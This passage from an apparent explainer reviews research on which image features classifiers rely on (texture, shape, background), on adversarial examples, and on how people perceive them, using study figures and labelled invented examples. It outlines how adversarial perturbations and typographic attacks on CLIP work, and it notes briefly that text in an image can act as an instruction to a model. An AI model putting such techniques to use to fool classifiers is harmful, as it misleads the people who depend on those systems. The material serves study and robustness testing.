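The six kinds of photograph are not enough for that, because every dressed dog wears a cat costume and every dressed cat wears a dog costume, so the program could get a perfect score by sorting the costumes. The tester has to add dogs dressed as dogs and cats dressed as cats, so that the costume no longer reveals the species. If the program still succeeds, the information about species is present, and better wording or further training may make it usable. If the program fails, the information may be missing, or it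 may be in a form too complicated for a simple program to read.

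## Finding which feature of the image decided the label

A classifier that labels a dressed-up dog "cat" may be responding to the felt ears, the striped tail, the animal's outline or the sofa it is sitting on. The label alone doesn't show which, and the training photographs may not have favoured one over another.

### Why training can leave the question open

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on photographs of smiling people with the word HAPPY written across them, and of unsmiling people with the word SAD. The classifier could learn to label every training photograph correctly either by reading the word or by recognising the expression.

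| Photograph | In training? | Label if the word decides | Label if the expression decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, marked HAPPY | Yes | Happy | Happy |
| Unsmiling, marked SAD | Yes | Sad | Sad |
| Smiling, marked SAD | No | Sad | Happy |
| Unsmiling, marked HAPPY | No | Happy | Sad |

Two more rules fit: answer "happy" only if both the word and the face are happy, or answer "happy" if either one is. So if a tester shows the classifier an unsmiling face marked HAPPY and it answers "happy", the tester can't be sure that it is relying on the word alone. The tester needs both kinds of conflicting photograph to tell the four rules apart.

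The number of rules that fit the training photographs grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose fur, face, outline and setting each have a cat version and a dog version, and all four match the animal in every training photograph. These features can combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and the training photographs cover two of them. A rule can give either label to each of the other 14, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 rules fit the training photographs perfectly. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), which proposes training several classifiers that fit the same data in different ways, notes that a classifier with no training errors may still be using the wrong feature.

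Networks prefer some of these rules to others. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) generated pictures of simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the trained networks on every combination of these features. There were three labels, so a network that used only colour would give the label matching the colour in 100% of the test pictures and the label matching the shape in 33.3%, by chance. A vision transformer and a simple fully connected network matched this pattern almost exactly. A small convolutional network also used colour most, but used some of the other features too. When the researchers left colour out, the networks used size most.

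The ranking was much the same over ten runs with different random starting points. Scimeca and colleagues attribute it to simplicity, because a rule about colour takes less information to describe than a rule about shape. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports a similar preference for simple features over abstract ones. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar effect in animals. An animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn a second signal that predicts food equally well.

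On this evidence, the classifier of happy and sad faces would probably use the printed word to choose the label, since the two words vary less than people's expressions do. This is a guess that someone could test by showing the classifier the photographs in which the word and the expression conflict.

### Cue-conflict images

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made such conflicts between an object's shape and its surface.

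1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles. They kept only pictures that four standard networks all labelled correctly.
2. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. It could give a cat the skin of an elephant, for example.
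3. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. In 80 of these the shape and texture came from the same category, so the analysis left them out.

Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers then calculated:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

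When images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people chose the shape in 95.9% of the decisions that matched either one. The figure for four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet was 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). ResNet-50 gave an image of a cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and none of its top three labels was a cat.

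Another ten people still showed a substantial shape bias when the researchers asked them to ignore the shape and choose the texture. The researchers also tested silhouettes filled with textures instead of images made by style transfer. People again favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker, so the size of that bias depends partly on how the images are made.

The shape bias formula leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. If a classifier gives 100 answers, of which 20 match the shape, 30 match the texture and 50 match neither, its shape bias is 20 / (20 + 30) = 40%. A classifier with 40 shape answers and 60 texture answers would also score 40%, even though all its answers match the shape or the texture.

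Shape bias also leaves out human answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. In the study that introduced error consistency, people chose the shape for about 78% of cue-conflict images. That fits a shape bias of 95.9% if they chose neither category for about one image in five. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that many of their images seemed hard for both people and networks. A tester should report the number of shape, texture and neither answers alongside the percentage.

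### The dispute over texture

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the images and to the way people answered. Style transfer carries over colours and pieces of outline as well as texture. It also applies the texture to the background, so the texture fills the whole image while the shape fills only part of it. The icons people clicked to answer were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

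Their own experiment suppresses one feature at a time, without putting features in conflict, and measures how much accuracy remains. They used 800 ordinary photographs in the same 16 categories, and 20 people took part. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape, meaning the outlines of parts such as an ear or a paw. A smoothing filter reduced texture while keeping the main edges, and conversion to grey removed colour. People chose from written category names instead of icons, and could also answer "not clear".

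The table gives accuracy as a share of what each observer scored on the unaltered photographs.

| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
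| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling leaves the texture inside each tile intact, so a network that relied only on texture should lose little accuracy. ResNet-50 with basic training lost nearly three-quarters of its accuracy on the 6 by 6 grid, but only about a fifth when the filter reduced texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Better training greatly reduced this reliance in the same ResNet-50 design, so the reliance is not a fixed property of convolutional networks.

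The comparison between shape and texture is less even than it looks in the table. By the paper's own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. Networks may have performed better on smoothed pictures partly because smoothing removed less. Shuffling also creates sharp edges between tiles, which could lower a network's performance for reasons unrelated to shape. The researchers acknowledge such side effects and add that some modern training methods already cut up or cover parts of pictures, which may prepare a network for the test. A ResNet-50 had labelled most of the photographs with high confidence, so the results may not apply to harder pictures.

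In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can recognise what cue-conflict images are supposed to contain by asking 88 people to name either the shape or the texture. After correction for chance, their agreement was 0.73 out of 1 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people can't agree on what a texture is, few texture answers don't show that they recognised the texture and preferred the shape.

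The usual scoring also considers only the 16 test categories. If a network's top three choices are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and "rabbit" is not among the 16, the test records "cat". Scored this way, networks correctly identify the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 30%, averaged over many networks. When they can use their full list of labels, the figures fall to 4% and 21%. A shape bias calculated from these averages would be 40% with the restricted list and 16% with the full one.

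Kim and colleagues built a replacement from 6,000 images in 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. For each image, they divide 1 by the rank the network gave the correct label, then average these values separately for shape and texture. A network that ranks the correct label 1st, 2nd and 4th for three images scores (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58. The texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the two scores. For a ResNet-50 with basic training, it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older cue-conflict images.

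An even balance on the new test is partly due to its design, because the shape and texture images come from different categories, and easier texture categories would have raised the texture preference. Kim and colleagues also criticise Burgert and colleagues for neglecting fine-grained texture and for using relative scores. The first criticism is fair, because the smoothing filter left much of that texture in place. The second is weaker, because Burgert and colleagues report each feature separately and give the original accuracies.

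Researchers still use the older cue-conflict test despite both critiques. *The Shape of Events* (2026) tests networks on cue-conflict images, shape-only images, and images with shuffled tiles.

### Preferring a feature and depending on it

Geirhos and colleagues found that people mostly classified their test images by shape, while older convolutional networks mostly used texture. That basic observation still holds, but it doesn't show that those networks need texture to recognise ordinary photographs. Texture bias isn't inevitable in a convolutional network either, since Geirhos and colleagues also found that the same ResNet-50 architecture developed a strong shape bias when they trained it on different images.

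Part of the dispute is about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, although each bottle has an outline. Burgert and colleagues count the outlines of an object's parts as shape. A network that recognises a dog from small patches containing an eye or a piece of ear could be using texture by the first definition and local shape by the second.

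Researchers agree more that older networks rely heavily on small details. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network called BagNet, which processes an image only in small patches and cannot learn how they fit together. With patches 9 pixels wide, its five most probable labels included the right one for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. The 2023 review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* adds that a BagNet made errors similar to those of several standard networks, although it could not use overall shape.

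Cue-conflict images measure which feature a classifier prefers when two features disagree. Suppression measures how much it depends on a feature when nothing contradicts the rest. Suppose the classifier of happy and sad faces follows the word in 90% of conflicting photographs. If it still labels 95% of faces correctly once the word is gone, it prefers the word but doesn't depend on it. If its accuracy drops to 50%, which is chance, it depends on the word completely. (These figures are invented.)

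The difference between how a classifier weighs conflicting features and how much it relies on each one matters for disguises. A false tail on a dog conflicts with the dog's other features, so it matters which features the classifier gives more weight. A hood hides the dog's real ears, so it also matters how much the classifier relies on them. A costume usually adds conflicting features and hides real ones.

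### How much the background contributes

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much classifiers rely on an object's background in *Noise or Signal*. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad categories, including dog, bird, insect and fish, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Some backgrounds came from another photograph of the same category, and others came from a random category.

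Cutting and pasting can lower accuracy by itself, but it affects both sets of images, so the difference between them isolates the effect of a misleading background. With random backgrounds, accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points lower for networks trained only on the nine categories. For about 35% of the original photographs, a network labelled the photograph correctly but failed when it saw the same object on a random background.

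Networks trained on pictures with the objects removed still chose the right category from the background alone about 40% to 50% of the time, against 11% for random guessing. For 87.5% of objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network answer with the background's category. This is a worst-case figure, because a single such background was enough for an object to count. More accurate networks were generally less affected by a change of background. Xiao and colleagues did not test people on these images, so their figures don't show how much more the networks relied on backgrounds than people do.

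Training on a huge collection of images and texts did not stop CLIP from relying on the background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested it on images that combine land birds and waterbirds with matching and conflicting backgrounds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds against water but 70.1% against land, and 99.1% of land birds against land but 90.5% against water. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that vision-language models that answer in words may also rely on the background when an object is missing or unclear.

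Results on unedited photographs are harder to interpret. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a collection of photographs of 45 kinds of animal in usual and unusual settings. CLIP does significantly worse on the photographs with unusual settings. But *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) points out that a bird against the sky is usually flying and further away, so its pose and apparent size change along with the background. CounterAnimal's creators also used CLIP's mistakes to decide which backgrounds counted as unusual. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that a fall in accuracy on such photographs does not necessarily mean that a model relies on backgrounds.

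### Covering the face, the costume and the setting

The same methods can show what made a classifier call the costumed dog a cat. The tester takes photographs of 100 dogs in cat costumes and makes three altered copies of each, one with the dog's face covered, one with the costume covered, and one with everything around the dog covered. The classifier labels all four versions. People look at the photographs and answer "What animal is this?" Each person sees only one version of each photograph, as in the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, because someone who has already seen the dog's face will remember it.

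These results are invented.

| Part covered | Classifier answers "cat" | People answer "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 4% |
| Face | 65% | 40% |
| Costume | 14% | 2% |
| Setting | 52% | 4% |

Covering the face raises people's "cat" answers by 36 percentage points, but the classifier's by only 3. People relied on the muzzle to recognise the disguise, while the classifier hardly used it. Covering the costume lowers the classifier's "cat" answers by 48 points, so the costume probably caused most of its mistakes. The setting has no effect on people's answers but accounts for some of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because more of the training photographs showed cats indoors.

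The changes don't have to add up to 62 points, because features can work together. Some of the 40% who answer "cat" when the face is covered may be guessing, which a "can't tell" option would reveal.

It helps to record the classifier's raw scores as well as its labels. Suppose covering the tail cuts the cat score's lead over the dog score from 4 to 3, so that confidence falls from 98.2% to 95.3%, while covering the ears instead cuts the lead from 4 to 1, and confidence falls to 73.1%. The label is "cat" every time, so a tester who looked only at labels would conclude that neither feature mattered. A tester who looked only at confidence would conclude that the ears matter more than eight times as much as the tail, although covering them reduces the lead by only three times as much.

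Replacing the background reveals more about its effect on the label than covering it does. Following Xiao and colleagues, the tester can paste each dog onto the background of another dog photograph and onto the background of a cat photograph, then compare the classifier's labels for the two images.

### What covering can mislead about

People understand that a black rectangle is hiding something, but a classifier treats it as part of the picture. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton". The predicted label often changed even when they covered the least important areas first. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, the predictions were largely unrelated to the original label.

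A classifier that has only the labels "cat" and "dog" can't output "crossword puzzle", so the tester wouldn't notice the same confusion. The black patch might shift the output towards either label, and the tester would mistake this for the effect of hiding the ears. To check, the tester can put patches of the same size and shape over unimportant parts of the costumed dogs, and over cats and dogs without costumes. If a patch on a dog's flank changes as many labels as a patch on its ears, the test hasn't shown whether the ears affect the label.

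The colour of the patch matters too. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, a tool that repeatedly covers parts of an image to find those that most affect the label, on a ResNet-50 with eight different patch colours. The parts LIME picked out with different colours overlapped hardly more than randomly chosen parts would.

The researchers found two remedies. With a vision transformer, a tester can delete some of the image's patches instead of painting over them. The small transformer they tested usually kept its label or gave a related one after the deletion. A convolutional network needs the whole rectangle of pixels, so a tester can't delete patches, but training on photographs with half their area blacked out made it much more stable. However, a network trained this way may not use the same features as the one the tester wanted to examine.

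Covering a feature can also fail to hide it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that replacing pixels with a fixed value doesn't necessarily remove information. If the tester blacks out the felt ears along their exact edges, the shape of two cat ears remains. A rectangle hides the outline better but may also hide part of the dog's head. The painted whiskers are especially hard to test because they are on the dog's face, and covering the face removes evidence for both animals.

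Covering one feature at a time can also miss features that are each enough to produce the label. If the ears alone or the tail alone would produce "cat", covering either one changes nothing, and both appear irrelevant. With a real costume, the tester can avoid most of these problems by taking pieces off the dog and photographing it again. For a costume with ears and a tail, four photographs are enough: one with both pieces, one with only the ears, one with only the tail, and one with neither. If the classifier outputs "dog" only when both pieces are off, either piece alone is enough to mislead it.

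## Images made to fool a classifier, and what people see in them

Adversarial examples are images that researchers make specifically to get a wrong label from a classifier. A cat costume may also fool a classifier, but it is made with people in mind. Adversarial examples come in three main kinds.

| Kind | Example | What people usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to an ordinary photograph | A panda that a network labels a gibbon | The original object, perhaps with some noise |
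| Patterns that look meaningless | Coloured static that a network labels a robin | No object |
| Visible additions | An apple with a note on it saying "iPod" | The object and the addition |

Psychologists have asked people about adversarial examples to test whether these images show that classifiers and people see differently. The results depend heavily on what people are asked.

### Small changes to a photograph

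An image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values, three for each pixel, each from 0 to 255. To make an adversarial example, a program calculates how a small change in each value would affect the classifier's scores. It then moves every value slightly in the direction that favours the wrong label, and usually repeats this many times while keeping the total change within a set limit.

In an invented example, a classifier's dog score leads its cat score by 4, so its confidence in "dog" is 98.2%. Changing any one of the image's 196,608 pixel values by one level, in the direction that favours "cat", reduces that lead by only 0.00004. Changing all of them this way reduces it by 7.86, so the cat score leads by 3.86 and the classifier answers "cat" with 97.9% confidence. If each value instead moved one level up or down at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the lead would typically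 change by about 0.02. This is why a network can classify an image correctly despite random noise but fail on a carefully chosen change of the same size.

The example assumes that the effects of small changes simply add up. *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) lists this near-linear behaviour among several proposed explanations for why such images fool networks, along with the shape of the boundaries between labels. Another explanation is that networks learn features that predict the label but are easily disturbed. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, describe networks trained on pictures in which a single pixel indicated the category. The networks learned to use only that pixel.

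Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that the change in the well-known panda image is smaller than one level of pixel brightness, so an ordinary image file can't store it. They also note that a change designed to fool one network often fools others, especially if it was designed to fool several at once.

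### Patterns that look meaningless

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed that a network could confidently label images in which people recognise nothing. They tested AlexNet, an early ImageNet network that mislabelled 42.6% of ordinary test photographs, and a smaller network for handwritten digits.

Their program kept the highest-scoring image so far for each label, altered copies at random, and replaced the old image whenever a copy scored higher. One version altered pixels individually, which produced something like television static. The other altered a formula that calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which produced patterns with symmetry and repetition.

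| Network | Pattern | Rounds | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits | Regular | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Regular | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Static rarely fooled the ImageNet network, although the program found static images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence for 45 labels. Regular patterns worked much better, and often contained a recognisable feature of the labelled object. The pattern for "baseball", for example, had red stitching on a white background.

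Nguyen and colleagues explain that a classifier only has to separate its categories, so it may label many images "baseball" that don't look like baseballs. Red stitching may be enough, because no other category has it. When the researchers removed some of the repeated elements from a pattern, the network's confidence often fell slightly, which suggests that it was responding to the number of elements rather than how they fit together.

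Dogs and cats were among the hardest categories to imitate. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network had seen more dogs and cats in training, or that a pattern resembling one breed also resembled others, so the network split the probability among several breeds. If the second explanation is right, adding up the probabilities for all dog breeds could still give high confidence in "dog".

The researchers also trained the networks to give these patterns a new label of their own. For digits, 15 rounds of training did not help, because the program kept finding new patterns that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence. For ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained ImageNet network also gave the new label to 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula, so it had apparently learned to detect the style of the patterns rather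 than their lack of meaning.

### Stickers and written words

Because a visible addition doesn't have to be subtle, it can still fool a classifier after changes of angle and lighting that would undo a tiny change to the pixels. A well-known example is a small, colourful sticker, optimised to work from many viewpoints, that makes networks label a banana beside it as a toaster. A plausible explanation is that the classifier has to choose one label for the whole picture, and the sticker is stronger evidence for "toaster" than the banana is for "banana".

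Written words have a similar effect on CLIP. When OpenAI, which developed the model, stuck a handwritten "iPod" note on an apple, CLIP labelled the apple an iPod, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), CLIP assigned a probability of 95.5% to "iPod" and 0.2% to "meerkat" for a photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times.

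Some of CLIP's internal units respond both to a thing and to symbols for it. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* (2021) suggests that this may help CLIP generalise but also make it easier to fool. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites research that found the effect in models of different sizes and traced it to particular steps in the later layers of CLIP's vision network.

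Newer vision-language models can make the same mistake. For *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues collected 1,162 photographs of objects with misleading words beside them. The words lowered accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 models, according to *Not What You Asked For*. Among models that answer in words, those with a larger language model were less vulnerable, even with the same kind of vision network. The 99 models are now at least a year and a half old, so the average may not apply to the newest ones. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes how text in a picture can also act as an instruction to the model.

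Models can also miss legible text. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) reports that vision-language models read only one layer of text when an image contains two legible layers.

For a costume test, this means checking the photographs for words. A collar tag with the word "Kitty" on it could produce the answer "cat" even if the felt ears had no effect. To measure the tag's effect, a tester can photograph the same dog with a blank tag, a tag with the word "cat" and a tag with an unrelated word. Westerhoff and colleagues found that words added by computer had much the same effect as handwritten ones, so the tester could also edit the tags digitally.

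### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested whether people can work out which label a machine gave an image. In most of their eight experiments, they told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to pick the machine's label from a set of options. They used five sets of images: the regular patterns and the static from Nguyen and colleagues, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with altered surfaces. They recruited 200 people online for each of the first seven experiments and 400 for the last.

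The table gives two measures of the results. Zhou and Firestone emphasised the share of participants who did better than chance. Dujmović and colleagues later calculated the average share of images for which participants chose the machine's label.

| Images | Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
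| Regular patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Regular patterns | Guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Regular patterns | "What is this?", with the same 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static | Match a label to one of 8 images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Choose the digit the machine reported | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
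| Altered objects | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures give very different impressions of the two experiments with 48 labels. A participant who guessed at random would match the machine on one image out of 48, on average. Anyone who matched it on two or more images counted as above chance, as did half of those who matched it on one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that by this method 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the machine. None of the 335 real participants matched it on half the images or more.

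Agreement was still about five times the chance level, so people were responding to something in the patterns. But much of the agreement came from a few images, such as a pattern for "chainlink fence" that looked like a chainlink fence. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

#### Different options and different images

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple clues such as colour to rule out unlikely options. To test this, they showed 200 people ten of the patterns, each with four labels to choose from. For half the participants, the three wrong labels were random. For the others, the researchers picked wrong labels that shared an obvious feature with the pattern. For example, the network had labelled a glowing orange curve a volcano, so the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

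People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% of the time when they were similar, where chance was 25%. The network had chosen "volcano" with more than 99% confidence while all three alternatives were on its list of labels.

People's agreement with the network also depended on which images they saw. Nguyen and colleagues had made five patterns for each label, and the network was equally confident about all of them. Dujmović and colleagues asked one group of people which pattern looked most like the category and which looked least like it, then tested two other groups. People chose the network's label well above chance for the patterns picked as most like the category, but less often than chance for those picked as least like it.

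People did not reliably agree with the networks' labels, even for patterns that fooled at least nine out of ten networks. Participants chose the networks' label more often than chance when the other options were random, and less often when the other options were similar. The researchers also generated new images that looked like static for two ImageNet networks and asked people which of three images matched a label. People did no better than chance overall, and no individual image scored significantly above chance.

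Zhou and Firestone's experiments show that a classifier's label for a strange image is often not arbitrary, since people can find some of the same clues. The reply by Dujmović and colleagues shows that these clues are usually too weak for people to identify the category, and that some images give people no clue. Random answer options make the task easy, while Dujmović and colleagues chose similar options to make it hard, so neither level of agreement is the "true" one.

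A tester should report how the options were chosen, along with the average agreement. For example, if the options are "cat" and "bicycle", nearly everyone could guess which label a classifier gave to a dog in a cat costume, but their guesses would be weak evidence of what animal they see.

### Nudging people's choices

#### With a brief look

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether changes designed to fool networks also affect people who see an image only briefly. They used photographs of dogs and cats, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. For each photograph, a program searched for a change that would make ten networks choose the other label in the pair. Each network had an extra first layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does, with more blur further from the centre. The program could change each colour value by up to 32 levels, enough for people to notice the noise.

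Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of high-contrast noise, and pressed a button for one of two categories. As a control, the researchers turned the adversarial change upside down before adding it to the photograph, so that it was just as strong but no longer matched the picture. This upside-down version changed two other networks' labels on fewer than 1.5% of images.

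Most participants made more mistakes with the adversarial change than with the control: 22 of 35 with cats and dogs, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with vegetables. Elsayed and colleagues show the size of the effect only in graphs. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for what seems to be the same data. The adversarial change raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% interval) compared with the control.

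People might have made more mistakes simply because the change hid something important, such as a dog's muzzle. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also used photographs for which both options were wrong. For example, they altered a photograph of an airplane so that networks labelled it a dog, then asked people whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the targeted animal more often than they would by chance, which hidden details alone wouldn't explain.

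Hidden details may still account for part of the higher error rate. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit, people got 13.5% of the adversarial images wrong, compared with 8.9% of the control images.

#### With unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels, and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given category. The researchers ran three versions of this test, each with almost 400 people.

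| First copy | Second copy | Choices favouring the first copy, above 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A cat, altered to look more like a cat to networks | The same cat, altered to look less like one | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object, altered towards "cat" | The same object, with the change mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object, altered towards "cat" | The same object, altered towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

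The table shows only cats, but the researchers tested several categories. Each version makes up for a weakness in another. In the first, the change might have made one cat sharper. The second compares changes with the same overall statistics, although one could still be easier to notice. In the third, people chose differently between the same two copies when the question changed from "more like a cat" to "more like a truck", so they weren't just picking the cleaner picture.

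The effect was small. At 2 levels, people in the third version chose the copy that the change favoured 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. If both followed the change on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, people followed it on 4% of pairs and the network on about 71%. Measuring a rate near 50% to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 independent answers.

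People were usually unaware of the influence. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary. The copies still looked like the original object, and people made relatively few mistakes when classifying single images, even with changes of 16 levels.

People also more often said that an image looked like the target category when it was made with a vision transformer than when it was made with a convolutional network, in direct comparisons of the two. The transformer's changes followed the edges in the photograph more closely, which may have made them more meaningful to people. Veerabadran and colleagues cite evidence that networks resist adversarial changes better when trained on more data, so the gap between people and networks may be smaller for newer models.

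### Making people see something else

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found image changes that had a much larger effect on people. They used networks that had gone through adversarial training, in which a program repeatedly searches for a small change that would fool the network, then trains the network to give the correct label anyway. After many such steps, fooling the network takes a more substantial change.

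The researchers used both these networks and an ordinary one to alter photographs. They showed each image for 200 milliseconds, with no noise mask afterwards, to 119 people recruited online. Participants then chose from nine categories, including dog, cat, bird and fish. They were not asked to guess a machine's answer, and they did not know which category the change was meant to suggest.

About 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category when the researchers made the largest changes they call small. When they aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. People's answers barely changed when the researchers used the ordinary network to make changes of the same size, or when they blended in part of a photograph from the target category.

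These changes are small only relative to the typical difference between two photographs. Gaziv and colleagues measure a change by squaring the change in each colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. With colours on a scale from 0 to 1, their limit was 30, while two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. Changing every colour value equally would reach that limit at about 20 levels out of 255. That is ten times the smallest change in the study by Veerabadran and colleagues, so the two studies don't conflict.

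The effect was much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so it did not depend on people seeing the images only briefly. But people generally needed a change about twice as large as the specially trained networks did for the same disruption. The study used only one network design, ResNet-50. It required answers from only two people per image, so its averages are more reliable than its results for any single picture.

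### What counts as a mistake

These experiments ask people different questions, and an answer to one can't substitute for an answer to another. In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels an altered photograph of a dog "cat", and large groups of people answer three questions about the photograph.

| Question | Answers that favour "cat" | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Which label did the machine give, "cat" or "bicycle"? | 75% | Whether people can guess the machine's answer |
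| Which of these two copies looks more like a cat? | 53% | Whether the change nudges people's choices |
| What animal is this? | 2% | Whether people see a cat |

Only the third question shows whether "cat" is a mistake. Since 98% of people still see a dog, the classifier has made a confident mistake, however well people can guess its answer. The 53% result doesn't change this, because it reflects only a slight preference between two pictures of a dog.

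If instead 60% of people answered "cat" to the third question, "dog" would no longer be a safe label. A classifier that answered "cat" would agree with most people but be marked wrong if it were scored against the original photograph's label. Elsayed and colleagues kept the original labels because they assumed their changes were too small to alter the true category. That assumption is reasonable if people with enough time still see the original object, but it fails for many of the images Gaziv and colleagues made. It is safer to ask people about the altered image, as the organisers of the bird-or-bicycle contest planned to do.

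Viewing time can also change what people see. Elsayed and colleagues describe an altered image of a spider that people often took for a snake when they saw it briefly, but not when they had longer to look.

People asked to label a meaningless pattern need the option "no recognisable object". Without it, they have to pick the least unsuitable label, as the classifier does, and if they agree with the classifier, it may only mean that both picked up on the same feature, such as a patch of orange. Zhou and Firestone compare such patterns to a cloud that looks like a dog, though nobody thinks it is one. If most people choose "no recognisable object", the classifier should have abstained.

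When an image includes a sticker or written words, the question put to people has to specify the object. For an apple with a note on it saying "iPod", the question "What fruit is on the table?" has a clear answer, but people could reasonably answer "apple" or "iPod" if asked "What does this picture show?"

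## Training classifiers to answer more as people do

A developer who learns that a classifier labels costumed dogs "cat" may want to retrain or replace it. Researchers have tried to make classifiers answer more as people do by training them on more images, using models that can generate images, and training on people's own answers. Most of these changes raised average agreement with people, but none of the studies set out to test disguises, so the averages are only indirect evidence of how a classifier would label a costumed dog.

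### More images and other training methods

In a laboratory comparison published in 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 networks and human participants on the same 17 sets of unusual images. The table shows nine of the networks. The table's averages leave out the mildest version of each distortion and any version on which people scored below 20%. Wolff, Klein and colleagues put people's average accuracy at 72% in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026).

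| Network | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | About 1 million | 55.9% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | About 1 million, with labels only for the last layer | 59.6% | 0.18 |
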